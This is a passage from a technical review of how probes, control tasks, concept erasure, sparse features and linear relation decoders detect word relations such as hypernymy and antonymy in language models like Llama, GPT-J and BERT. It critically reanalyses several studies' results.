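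A probe could pass both tests by combining the shortcuts and accepting any two similar words of which the second is more general. Catching it requires false pairs in which the words are also similar and the second is also more general. Ravichander and colleagues built such pairs for BERT. For example, "building" is a broader term for "skyscraper" but "vehicle" isn't, although buildings and vehicles are both objects. Pairs from other relations can also help catch the probe. "Wheel" and "car" are similar words, but a wheel is part of a car, not a kind of car.

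In the study by Ravichander and colleagues mentioned earlier, a probe did well in an easier condition but fell close to chance when both words were new. Cao and colleagues say the broader terms were new in the easier condition, but in the original paper those terms had already appeared in the probe's training data, and only the narrower terms were new. With many examples of "building" and "vehicle", the probe could have learned which words count as buildings and which as vehicles, one category at a time, which wouldn't help with a new category. However, the data had only nine broader terms, so the probe had few examples from which to learn a general rule, and its failure doesn't show that BERT's vectors lack one.

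### A stricter probe of six relations

Cao and colleagues use separated words, rival relations and reversed pairs together for the bilinear probe described earlier. They also exclude pairs of words from the same sentence. An earlier probe of BERT's hypernym hierarchy worked well only on such pairs, and sharing a sentence may have made the task easier.

The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B and for fastText's fixed vectors. As before, all scores are relative to random vectors. The "both orders" columns give the share of pairs for which the probe was right in both directions.

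| Relation of the second word to the first | Llama, F1 | Llama, both orders | fastText, F1 | fastText, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader term | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Narrower term | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Whole | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Part | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Synonym | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Antonym | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Llama does better than fastText on the four relations that have a direction, but not on synonyms or antonyms. Its best scores are modest, and for parts and wholes, most of the correct answers no longer count once the probe has to be right in both orders.

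Cao and colleagues also removed either the word or its context from the representations. For Llama, removing the word lowered the both-orders score for broader terms by 0.17 on average, while removing the context lowered it by only 0.02. So the information about the relation's direction came almost entirely from the words themselves. We would expect this if the probe compared how general the words are, but it is also compatible with a real hypernym relation between their meanings.

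Another of their tests suggests that generality isn't the whole explanation. They trained the probe only on direct links, such as robin to bird, and tested it on longer chains, such as robin to animal. Longer chains end in more general words, so a probe that measured only generality should score higher on them. But Llama's score fell as the chains got longer, and at nine steps it was below that of random vectors. The probe seems to work only when the two words are also fairly similar.

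A probe may score low because it has too little training data, even if the vectors encode the relation. The matrix for each relation in Llama has almost 17 million weights (4,096 × 4,096), and the dataset had only 125 distinct antonym pairs. FastText's matrix has 90,000 weights, which may partly explain why it did slightly better on antonyms. Cao and colleagues suggest instead that antonymy depends heavily on the particular words, which fixed vectors represent well.

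Proietti and Lenci (2025) looked in Llama 2 7B for a single direction that separates part-whole pairs from other pairs. Using about 1,000 pairs, they found such directions only within particular categories, such as vehicles and mammals. A probe trained on one category could therefore look successful without detecting anything common to all part-whole pairs.

### Control tasks

Better test pairs make shortcuts less useful, while control tasks measure how much a probe could achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks for parts of speech in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, a language model from 2018. They assigned each distinct word one of 45 parts of speech at random, used that label wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels are unrelated to grammar, the probe can only succeed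 by identifying each word and remembering its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy to 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random labels, so selectivity fell to 4.5. This larger probe could have learned almost any labelling of the words, which is not apparent from its accuracy on real parts of speech alone. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real parts of speech by only 0.1 points.

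Simple probes can memorise too. Hewitt and Liang also used a bilinear probe to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. It scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on a control task in which each word was always attached to itself, the first word or the last word.

Researchers disagree about how much control accuracy reveals about the probe itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probe used vectors from a randomly initialised model, so control accuracy depends on the representations as well as the probe. This matters when researchers compare layers. Hewitt and Liang found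 that ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, perhaps because words are easier to identify in the first layer. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe's ability to recover the input token dips in the middle layers of newer models, so words don't simply become harder to identify with depth.

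The original design also adds little once the words have been separated. A probe can't predict the random label of a word that was missing from its training data, so it will do no better than chance on the control task. On the real task, it may still use the regions where typical broader terms lie. The control has to match the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a different problem. Its probes predict success or failure from hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but they might only detect a state's position in the text, since some positions have higher success rates. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between states and labels.

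All 50 probes in its main analysis did better on the real labels than on these shuffled ones. The average gap in AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. For hypernymy, the equivalent would be to shuffle the labels among all pairs that end in "animal". A probe that reads only the second word would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

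Researchers can also compare a probe with a classifier that receives only the surface text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for probes that predict what capabilities a request calls for. On Llama 3.1 8B, probe accuracy fell from 94.02% on ordinary requests to 60.45% on 220 requests with misleading wording. The accuracy of a classifier that only counted words fell from 83.26% to 38.64%. The probe had access to more than the wording, but a good part of its accuracy on ordinary requests depended on the wording.

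### Erasing what the probe found

To find out whether the model uses what a probe has found, researchers can remove the probed direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If d is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the simplest version replaces each hidden state h with

h′ = h − (h·d)d

so that nothing remains along d. Other directions may carry the same information, and methods such as LEACE therefore remove everything that a linear probe could use to predict the label, while changing the vectors as little as possible. If the model then behaves as before, it may not use what the probe found, or it may have the same information in a form that a linear method can't remove.

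The test of selective change applies here too. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) defines ideal erasure as changing the model's answer for every input that belongs to the target concept and for no others. It finds that some units respond to several concepts over the same range of values, so suppressing such a unit completely would damage all of them. It proposes suppressing a unit strongly only at values distinctive of the target.

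Erasing one attribute can be useful. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove information about each document's language from embeddings of Swiss court case summaries. Searches for the matching summary in another language improved in every case but one, where they were already perfect. The paper also tested the altered embeddings on unrelated tasks, because erasure may remove other useful information.

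Newer tests on language models check for damage closer to the target. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) edits a model's weights to remove eleven concepts, then measures accuracy on the erased concept, on similar subjects and on general knowledge. Accuracy on similar subjects is the stricter test of selectivity, because a crude edit could spare general knowledge and still damage everything near the target. The paper then trains the edited model on related text that doesn't contain the answers, to see whether the erased knowledge returns.

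*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) also distinguishes producing knowledge from recognising it. After erasure, models did much worse at writing an answer than at choosing one of four, even when the researchers had tuned the erasure on multiple-choice questions. A model that no longer produces "animal" after "a dog is an" might therefore still choose it from a list of options.

These studies erase subjects or attributes rather than a relation between two words, and erasing a relation is harder to interpret. If a hypernym probe actually detects how general a word is, erasing its direction could still stop the model from completing "a robin is a" with "bird", which would look like evidence that the model uses hypernymy. A better test would make the model choose between "bird" and "fish", which are about equally general. Huang and colleagues' RAVEL applies a similarly strict standard to probes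 of single attributes.

A model's correct answers may also come from something other than the relation. Ravichander and colleagues had BERT complete 576 sentences such as "a robin is a ...", choosing from nine categories. BERT was right 67.5% of the time, but picking the category whose word2vec vector was closest to the word's was right 60.6% of the time. When they put the sentences in the plural, BERT's accuracy fell to 44.1%, and it got both versions right for only 36.6% of the words, compared with 43.8% for word2vec. An erasure that lowered BERT's score on the singular sentences might therefore have removed information about general similarity and left any knowledge of hypernymy intact.

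## What happens when similarity, probes and sparse features are tested on the same word pairs?

The methods described so far are hard to compare because each study uses its own words and models. Diera and Scherp applied cosine similarity, linear probes and sparse features to the same word pairs in three open models: Pythia-70M (6 layers, 70 million parameters), GPT-2 (12 layers, 124 million parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B. Their study appeared in the proceedings of LREC, a conference on language resources, in May 2026.

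The dataset contained 5,000 word pairs from WordNet, 1,000 each labeled synonym, antonym, hypernym, hyponym and random (no relation). A fifth of the pairs went into the test set, which shared no words with the training set. Each pair appeared in three sentences, "The word A relates to B", "A and B are connected" and "Consider A and B together", for a total of 15,000 sentences.

### Cosine similarity

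Antonyms lie close together in word vectors, but a language model could separate them as it processes them. To check, Diera and Scherp gave the models isolated words and compared average cosine similarities within and between the groups at the input, a middle layer and the last layer. In Pythia, synonyms and antonyms differed modestly at the input, but the difference disappeared in later layers. In GPT-2 and Llama, the averages for the groups became almost identical, though a slight difference returned in Llama's last layer.

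This agrees with the earlier evidence that cosine is a poor guide to relations, but the experiment may make cosine look worse than it is. Hidden states often share a large component, which can dominate the cosine. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998. Subtracting their shared part, (100, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

Diera and Scherp apply a correction of this kind for the probes, rescaling every coordinate to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before training, but they describe no such step for the cosines. They also gave the probes whole sentences but computed the cosines from words without context. Some of the gap between the two methods may therefore come from these differences in preparation. Preparation does matter for older word vectors. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (2026) reports that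 the cosines of synonyms and antonyms separate cleanly after the contrasting map mentioned earlier passes word2vec and GloVe vectors through a light non-linear projection.

### What the probes recover

Diera and Scherp trained a softmax classifier at every layer to predict the five labels from each sentence's average hidden state. The table shows each model's accuracy at its best layer and, for Llama, the average over all layers. Guessing would get about 0.20.

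| Relation | Pythia-70M, best layer | GPT-2, best layer | Llama, best layer | Llama, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Hyponym | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Hypernym | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Synonym | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Random | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

On Llama, the probe correctly labels almost all antonyms, even though it could also label them as synonyms, hypernyms or hyponyms. This is strong evidence that Llama's hidden states contain information that distinguishes opposites from other related words.

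It is less clear what the probes use to recognise antonyms. Many opposites differ only by a prefix or suffix, such as "happy" and "unhappy" or "careful" and "careless", and the filters that Diera and Scherp describe would let such pairs through. A probe could learn to recognise the prefix, which would also work on new words. Part of speech may help too. Adjective pairs make up 11% of the dataset, and adjectives in WordNet have no broader or narrower terms, so a probe that recognises a pair of adjectives can rule out two of the labels. A classifier given only spelling and part of speech would show how much of the 0.98 score these cues can explain. Even Pythia, the smallest model, does best on antonyms, which is consistent with a surface cue but doesn't prove that the probes use one.

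Diera and Scherp describe a stable order of difficulty in which antonymy is easiest, followed by hyponymy, hypernymy and synonymy. The top of this order holds in all three models, but the bottom doesn't hold on Llama, where synonymy and hypernymy are level at the best layer and synonymy is ahead on average. The reported margins of error for these two scores, 0.03 each, look too small. With about 200 test pairs per relation, sampling alone should give a 95% interval of about ±0.06 at this accuracy. Diera and Scherp may have treated the three sentences made from each pair as independent cases.

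To find the depth at which relations appear, they also computed a centre of mass for each relation, the average layer number weighted by the probe's accuracy at each layer. It was near the middle for every relation and model, and they infer that the signals concentrate in the middle layers. But a probe that was equally accurate at every layer would also have its centre of mass in the middle. Accuracy varies so little with depth that the centre of mass was almost bound to be near the middle. In Llama, for example, the best layer's accuracy is only 0.02 to 0.09 above the average across layers. The results better support their other conclusion, that no layer specialises in relations.

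The probes depended on the wording more than the best-layer scores suggest. Diera and Scherp tested the Llama probes on a new sentence, "A occurs with B", and on the bare pair "A B". Averaged over relations and layers, accuracy fell from 0.72 with the original wording to 0.47 on the new sentence and 0.55 on the bare pair. At the best layer, it was 0.84 with the original wording, 0.92 on the new sentence and 0.74 on the bare pair. They interpret the best-layer figures as a sign that the relation signals are mostly independent of wording, but picking the best of 32 layers after seeing the results favours that conclusion.

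### Reversing the pairs

To test direction, Diera and Scherp swapped the two words in each sentence for the hypernym, hyponym and random pairs. They also swapped the labels "hypernym" and "hyponym" to match, while random pairs kept their label. Each cell gives the best accuracy for the original order, then for the reversed order.

| Pairs | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | 0.69, 0.60 | 0.71, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |
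| Hyponym | 0.67, 0.43 | 0.74, 0.45 | 0.89, 0.65 |
| Random | 0.67, 0.64 | 0.75, 0.71 | 0.91, 0.91 |

Most scores for pairs in their original order are higher than in the first table. For Llama, hypernyms score 0.88 instead of 0.75 and hyponyms 0.89 instead of 0.84. This is probably because the reversal test contains no synonyms or antonyms, which leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from. Removing those two options would require either a new probe with three labels or the old probe with two of its outputs ignored, and the paper doesn't specify which. Ignoring outputs could never turn a right answer into a wrong one, yet Llama's score for random pairs fell slightly, from 0.93 to 0.91. This suggests a new probe or a somewhat different set of test sentences. Either way, the reversal task is probably easier, and the two tables aren't directly comparable.

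The scores still contain information about direction. A probe that ignored word order would give the same answer to (dog, animal) and (animal, dog), so it could be right about at most one of them, and its accuracies in the two orders would add up to at most 1. The accuracies for Llama add up to 1.69 for hypernym pairs and 1.54 for hyponym pairs. If both accuracies came from the same layer, the probe would have to be right in both orders for at least 69% of the hypernym pairs and 54% of the hyponym pairs. These minimums are approximate because the best layers often differ between the two orders. For Pythia's hyponym pairs, the same calculation gives only 10%.

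Llama's hidden states therefore seem to reflect the order of the words. This must come from the model's own processing, because the probe receives only an average over tokens, and before the first layer that average is essentially the same in both orders. But the probe may be passing this test just by comparing how general the two words are.

Diera and Scherp interpret the larger drop for hyponym pairs as a bias in the models, which they think represent hypernymy more robustly than hyponymy. The labels make this hard to accept, because if each row of the table follows the same pairs, the right answer for a reversed hyponym pair is "hypernym", and the 0.65 would show that the probe often fails to recognise hypernymy. The paper is also inconsistent about which word order counts as hypernymy. Its overview of the data gives dog → animal as the example of a hypernym, but its description of the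 reversal test labels "The word animal relates to dog" as hypernymy.

The drop could also come from the data. The hypernym and hyponym pairs are separate samples from WordNet and may differ incidentally, such as in how rare their words are. A probe could use that difference to predict the label in the original order, but after the reversal the same difference would lead to the wrong label.

### A similar experiment with a different result

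The closest thing to a replication is the bilinear probe that Cao and colleagues tested independently. They also used Llama 3.1 8B, labels from WordNet and separate words for training and testing, but their scores were far lower. Before they subtracted the results for random vectors, Llama's F1 was 0.49 for hypernyms, 0.46 for hyponyms and 0.15 each for synonyms and antonyms. The probe was right in both orders for 25% of the hypernym pairs, compared with the minimum of roughly 69% given above.

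F1 isn't the same as accuracy, because it also counts false alarms, but the difference between the results is too large for that to be the whole explanation. A more important reason may be that Cao and colleagues took the two words from separate sentences, while Diera and Scherp used sentences containing both words, so the model could work out how they are related. One experiment therefore tests whether the relation can be read out after the model has processed both words together, and the other tests whether it can be read out from two vectors that the model computed separately. *A visual observation* mentions earlier work on BERT that suggests how a model might relate two words in the same text. That work found that some attention heads, which pass information between tokens, consistently link related words. But they linked synonyms as well as antonyms, so they wouldn't be enough to tell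 the two apart.

Antonymy changes most between the two experiments, from the easiest relation to one of the hardest. Reading the words together may especially help with recognising opposites. But Cao and colleagues also used only nouns, which excludes pairs like "happy" and "unhappy". They had 125 distinct antonym pairs, while the other study had about 800 for training alone. Repeating the sentence experiment with nouns that don't share a stem would help separate these explanations.

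### Injecting and removing sparse features

The last part of the study tests whether a small set of sparse features can control the probe's answer. Diera and Scherp used ready-made sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features each. For Llama, these may come from the collection that He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained for every layer of the model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Convert the hidden states into sparse features and train a probe on the features.
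2. For each relation, rank the features by the absolute size of their weight in this probe.
3. Choose how many to keep. The reference is the effect of the top 327 features, 1% of the total, on the relation's score. The smallest number on a preset list that reached 90% of this effect was 256 for Llama and 296 for the other two models.
4. Inject the chosen features into random pairs, or set them to zero in pairs that have the relation, and record the probe's answer. Here "random" isn't an allowed answer, so the probe must choose one of the four relations.

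The results for Llama were:

| Relation | Injection: rise in the share of random pairs read as the relation | Removal: share of the relation's pairs no longer recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Antonym | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Hypernym | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Hyponym | 0.75 | 0.41 |

The small models responded much less. Injection raised the share by 0.02 to 0.09 on GPT-2 and by 0.16 to 0.25 on Pythia, and removal never affected more than 21% of pairs. Randomly chosen features had less than 10% of the effect of the selected ones.

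Part of the effect on Llama follows from the procedure. In a linear probe, a relation's score is a weighted sum of the feature activations, so removing a feature subtracts its term. Diera and Scherp selected the features with the largest weights in the same probe, so they changed the features that most affect its output. Random features tend to have smaller weights, and most sparse features are inactive on any given input, so the random control was likely to have little effect anyway. Features selected for a different relation, or by a probe trained on shuffled labels, would be a stricter control.

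But the procedure doesn't guarantee a large effect. It barely changed the probe's answers on GPT-2, whereas on Llama less than 1% of the features can control them. Diera and Scherp attribute the difference to model size, but the models also have different autoencoders, which may differ in quality.

The injection effects on Llama are also close to their maximum. Before injection, the probe must assign each random pair to one of the four relations, so the four starting shares average 0.25. If all four tests use the same layer, the average rise can't exceed 0.75, and the actual average was 0.72. Injection therefore makes the probe classify nearly any pair as the chosen relation. The differences in effect between relations may mostly reflect how often the probe assigned pairs to each one before injection.

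Injecting hypernymy's features has a large effect and removing them has a small one, so Diera and Scherp conclude that hypernymy is stored redundantly. They conclude that hyponymy depends on a compact set of features. The shares in the removal column, 0.35 for hypernymy and 0.41 for hyponymy, hardly support this. The contrast is stronger in the margin between the correct relation and its closest rival, which removal reduced by 0.18 standardised units for hypernymy and 0.94 for hyponymy. But synonymy also has a large injection effect and a small removal effect, and its share in the removal column is lower than hypernymy's.

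These results don't identify a single feature for any relation. The smallest set on the preset list had 32 features, and on Llama it took 256 to reach 90% of the reference effect, so the probe's evidence is spread over hundreds of features. The rest of the evidence could be spread over many more, because the reference itself used only 327. Diera and Scherp also don't report how much the sets for different relations overlap, or whether removing the antonym features makes the probe worse at recognising hyponyms. Without those results, the experiment can't show selective change even in the probe.

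Diera and Scherp acknowledge that they measured the effects of their interventions only on the probe, and that such interventions can exaggerate causal effects when features interact. They also studied only base models, not models trained to follow instructions, and note that the way WordNet organizes English may not apply to other languages. As a next step, they suggest measuring the effect on the words a model produces.

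Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested whether changing sparse features changes a model's answers about relations such as country to capital. They looked for groups of features that become active together on a handful of prompts, some for concepts, such as a particular country, and others for relations. Removing a group changed the model's output in predictable ways, and amplifying it produced counterfactual answers. Combining a relation group with a concept group changed both parts of the answer at once. These experiments show that sparse features can affect how a model produces the object of a relation, but they don't test whether a model uses similar features to recognise that two given words are synonyms or opposites.

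## Does a linear map fitted to one relation encode only that relation?

Most of the experiments so far give a method both words of a pair and have it identify the relation between them. A linear relation decoder receives only the subject, such as "France", and has to produce the object, "Paris". Each relation has its own map, but a map fitted to one relation may also give right answers for others. Such a map has captured something more general than the relation it was fitted to.

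### Deriving the decoder

Hernandez and colleagues don't train their maps on labelled examples. They derive them from the model's own computation. Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the hidden state at the last token of the name, at some intermediate layer, and let o be the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model produces "trumpet". With the rest of the prompt fixed, o depends on s through some function F:

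o = F(s)

F runs through many layers and is far from linear overall. But a smooth function is roughly linear close to any given point, so near a particular subject s₀,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the output changes with the j-th number of the input. Multiplying out gives Js + (F(s₀) − Js₀), which has the form Ws + b.

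An approximation made at Miles Davis might hold only for musicians with very similar vectors. If F is nearly linear over all musicians, however, the Jacobian will be about the same at each of them, and averaging will reduce the noise. Hernandez and colleagues therefore use eight subjects:

W = average of Jᵢ and b = average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ

Each of the eight prompts starts with the other seven facts as examples, so that the model is likely to answer with an instrument.

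The resulting W turns out to be too weak. In four relations that the researchers checked, the outputs for two subjects differed by 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as W predicted. They link this to layer normalisation, a step inside the network that rescales vectors. Their remedy is to multiply W by a constant β, which gives the final decoder:

R(s) = βWs + b

They set β once per model. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that supplies most of their results, it is 2.25.

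Varying β also shows how much of a decoder's success depends on the subject. Hernandez and colleagues measure faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the decoder's top token matches the model's own. They count only facts that the model gets right and compare only the first token of the object. At β = 0 the decoder gives the same answer for every subject, and its faithfulness, averaged over all relations, is still 0.17. It rises to 0.43 at β = 1 and 0.59 at β = 2.25.

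### Which relations fit a linear map

The dataset covers 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, including capitals, past tenses, and stereotypes such as the gender people associate with an occupation. The table shows some of the results for GPT-J, with the last column taken from the editing test described below.

| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
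| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Occupation to gender | 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Adjective to antonym | 95 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Faithfulness exceeded 0.60 for almost half of the relations. It reached 0.69 for antonyms, although the word-vector offsets discussed earlier failed on them. An offset adds the same vector to every word, whereas a matrix can change each word differently. Hernandez and colleagues found that three alternatives did worse than the full decoder in GPT-J. These were a pure offset (s + b), a linear regression fitted to the same eight examples, and the full procedure applied to the name's input vector, before any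 layer had processed it. The last result suggests that the early layers add facts about the subject that the decoder then reads out.

Most of the relations that fail have names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model can't encode these relations linearly at a single layer because they have too many possible answers. The number of answers can't be the whole explanation, since the antonym relation has 95 answers and does well, while the relation between Pokémon characters and their evolved forms has 44 and scores only 0.15.

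A readable fact might still play no part in the model's answer. In the editing test, Hernandez and colleagues try to make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. They take the final state o′ that the model computes for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and run the decoder backwards to find the change in the subject's state that should produce it:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice they invert only the strongest directions of W (198 of 4,096 for instruments), because the weak ones would add mostly noise. They then add Δs to Davis's hidden state and let the model continue. The edit counts as a success if the model's top answer is "guitar". On average 81% of edits succeeded, and almost every relation scored higher on editing than on faithfulness.

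This is good evidence that the model uses the directions in W, but weaker evidence that those directions are specific to one relation. Hernandez and colleagues compare each edit to replacing Davis's hidden state with Stevens's, which would also change the birthplace and everything else. The edits perform about as well, but the test scores only the instrument, so it can't distinguish an edit that changes one attribute from one that changes all of Davis's attributes to Stevens's.

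### Applying each decoder to other relations

Christ and colleagues test specificity directly by applying each decoder to the subjects of every other relation. The shares of correct answers form a square table, with each decoder's score on its own relation along the diagonal. The following numbers are invented to show how to read such a table.

| Decoder fitted to | Tested on city to country | Tested on dish to country | Tested on adjective to antonym |
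|---|---|---|---|
| City to country | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Dish to country | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Adjective to antonym | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Every decoder in this table does best on its own relation, but that alone doesn't make it specific to that relation. A better measure is the gap, in each column, between the diagonal entry and the best score from any other decoder. For dishes the gap is 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05, so the city decoder does almost as well on dishes as the dish decoder. The gap is 0.18 for cities and 0.70 for antonyms, but the antonym gap is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because a decoder that outputs countries could never have named an antonym. That comparison is like testing a probe on random pairs. A guessing baseline is also needed, because if 30% of the dishes were Italian, a decoder that always answered "Italy" would score 0.30 on them.

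Christ and colleagues ran the test on GPT-J, first with the 47 relations of Hernandez and colleagues and then with an extended set of 79 that deliberately included overlapping ones. They found similar patterns in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Their definition of faithfulness differs from the one above because they compare the decoder's top token with the true object and describe no filter for facts the model knows, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of Hernandez and colleagues. It is also unclear from the paper whether the decoders in this test came from Jacobians or from training on the true objects.

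Some decoders were interchangeable. Three relations in the dataset link occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics to a gender. Each of their decoders scored around 0.65 on all three relations, and the occupation decoder did better on characteristics than the decoder fitted to characteristics. The decoders for the inside and outside colours of fruit were also interchangeable, with scores around 0.3. Larger groups of relations formed around countries, with cities, landmarks, languages or people's names as subjects, and around antonyms, with adjectives, nouns or other parts of speech as subjects. Decoders scored zero on relations from groups that had nothing in common with their own.

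Another block contained decoders that mostly copied the subject. When a theorem is named after a mathematician, a map that returns its input usually gives the mathematician's name, and it does equally well for a chip named after its manufacturer. The decoder for a word's first letter even worked for superlatives, because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

Christ and colleagues base their conclusion about coarse properties on these blocks. Their conclusion seems right for countries, although this partly depends on how finely one divides relations. "City in country" and "landmark in country" could count as one relation, being located in a country, that applies to two kinds of subject. A decoder that works for both would then be as general as a relation decoder should be.

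The gender result is weaker than it looks because there are only two possible answers. Always giving the more common one would be right at least half the time, and 0.65 isn't far above that. Each relation also has only 19 to 38 examples, so the differences among the three decoders could be due to chance.

Results for other gender relations suggest that the decoders don't all encode a single gender property. Christ and colleagues expected decoders for the gender of authors, actors, athletes and scientists to join the same block, but these formed a separate one. A decoder fitted to occupations such as "nurse" and "carpenter" evidently doesn't work on people's names, so it decodes gender only as occupations and similar words represent it. The age relations, such as the young of an animal and the typical age of people in an occupation, did not form a block.

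Antonyms fit the conclusion least well. A country decoder can extract a country that the subject's vector already contains, but "antonym" is not a single property with a value for each word. A decoder that gives the opposites of both adjectives and nouns has to change each word in a way that depends on the word, which is closer to computing a relation.

### A shared model for many relations

A single decoder for GPT-J has almost 17 million weights, and 47 of them have about 788 million. Christ and colleagues trained a tensor network with under a million weights that takes a vector for the relation and builds the relation's matrix from a small set of shared parts. It gave better answers than both separately trained low-rank maps and Jacobian decoders estimated from eight examples, which scored 0.41 on average.

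This comparison favours the shared model, because it was trained on the true objects. On facts left out of its training, it did at least as well as always giving the most common answer for only 34 of the 47 relations. On the extended set it averaged 0.42, against 0.30 for always giving the most common answer. Overlap between relations also can't fully explain the compression, since the 47 relations overlap little. Most of their decoders did best on the relation they were fitted to.

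In a harder test, the shared model had to build a decoder for a relation it had not been trained on, given only the vector for the relation's description. On the extended set, it succeeded only when the training relations included a near-duplicate, as one would expect if it was choosing among a few coarse properties.

Christ and colleagues got a different result with arithmetic. They trained the shared model on three quarters of 50 relations, such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 3", and tested it on the rest, where its faithfulness averaged 0.96. A coarse property of the input number can't explain this, because the right answer for 13 is 19 under "number plus 6" and 10 under "number minus 3". When they replaced the relations' vectors with random ones, performance on unseen examples collapsed, so the model was using information about the relation in those vectors.

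Linear maps can therefore capture a relation precisely, but arithmetic is an unusually favourable case. All 50 relations are versions of one operation, and many of the unseen ones were similar to relations used in training, as "plus 7" would be if training included "plus 6" and "plus 8". The shared model was also trained on correct sums, so it may add numbers by a linear method that GPT-J doesn't use.

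### Two relations with the same subjects

Comparing capitals with largest cities tests specificity better than comparing cities with antonyms, because both relations have the same subjects and the same kind of answer. Rohweder and colleagues ran such a test on OLMo-3-7B, using 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city and for which the model answers both questions correctly. For Australia, for example, the decoders must give Canberra as the capital and Sydney as the largest city.

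Each decoder is the sum of a part that depends on the subject, βWs, and a constant, b. They combined the constant from one relation with the matrix from the other, rather than applying a whole decoder to the other relation, and counted the correct answers. They did the same with 24 athletes, using the relations "plays the sport" and "plays the position".

| Constant taken from | Subjects | With its own matrix | With the other relation's matrix | Constant alone |
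|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

Swapping the matrix made little difference in three of the four cases. The constant for capitals still produced 12 capitals when the matrix came from the decoder for largest cities. So the constant contains most of what distinguishes these two relations, and the matrix mainly supplies information about the subject.

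A constant can do this because of the way the model chooses a token. Each candidate token t has a vector uₜ, and its score is, apart from a rescaling that leaves the ranking unchanged,

uₜ·(βWs) + uₜ·b

Only the first term depends on the country. If the matrix stays the same, replacing the largest-city constant with the capital constant changes Canberra's score by the same amount whether the subject is Australia or Brazil. The constant can therefore raise the scores of cities that are typical capitals, but it can't encode which country each belongs to. That information has to come from the subject's vector, which presumably raises the scores of both Canberra and Sydney when the subject is Australia. The additive probes discussed earlier had the same limitation.

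A matrix taken from a question about cities evidently helps to produce cities. When Rohweder and colleagues took the matrix from a prompt about currencies, the capital constant produced 6 capitals instead of 12, and the largest-city constant produced 5 largest cities.

The numbers are small, and the researchers set β after seeing an earlier version of the analysis that used many of the same subjects. Even the original decoders gave the right city for only about half of the countries. But when the team re-estimated the constants 500 times from other subjects, the swapped decoders' scores stayed within one or two subjects of the original decoders' scores on average.

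The best test would use the father and mother relations, since the dataset lists both parents for 748 people and the answers to both relations are people's names. But the decoders for these relations almost never give the right answer, so the test would have no working decoders to swap.

### Predicting faithfulness without the relation

If the matrix mainly brings out what the subject's vector already contains, we should be able to predict from the subjects alone which relations will have good decoders. Rohweder and colleagues test this in their main experiment. They define faithfulness as agreement with the model's top answer, whether or not that answer is true, and they choose the layer and β separately for each relation. On OLMo-3-7B, the decoder for capitals agreed with the model 87.5% of the time and the decoder for fathers 7.5%. These scores include the subjects used to estimate the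 decoders, which matters most for relations with few subjects, such as capitals, where there are only 24 countries.

Their predictor, the entity lens, uses the same Jacobian calculation but replaces the question with the neutral prompt "France is known for". The procedure is:

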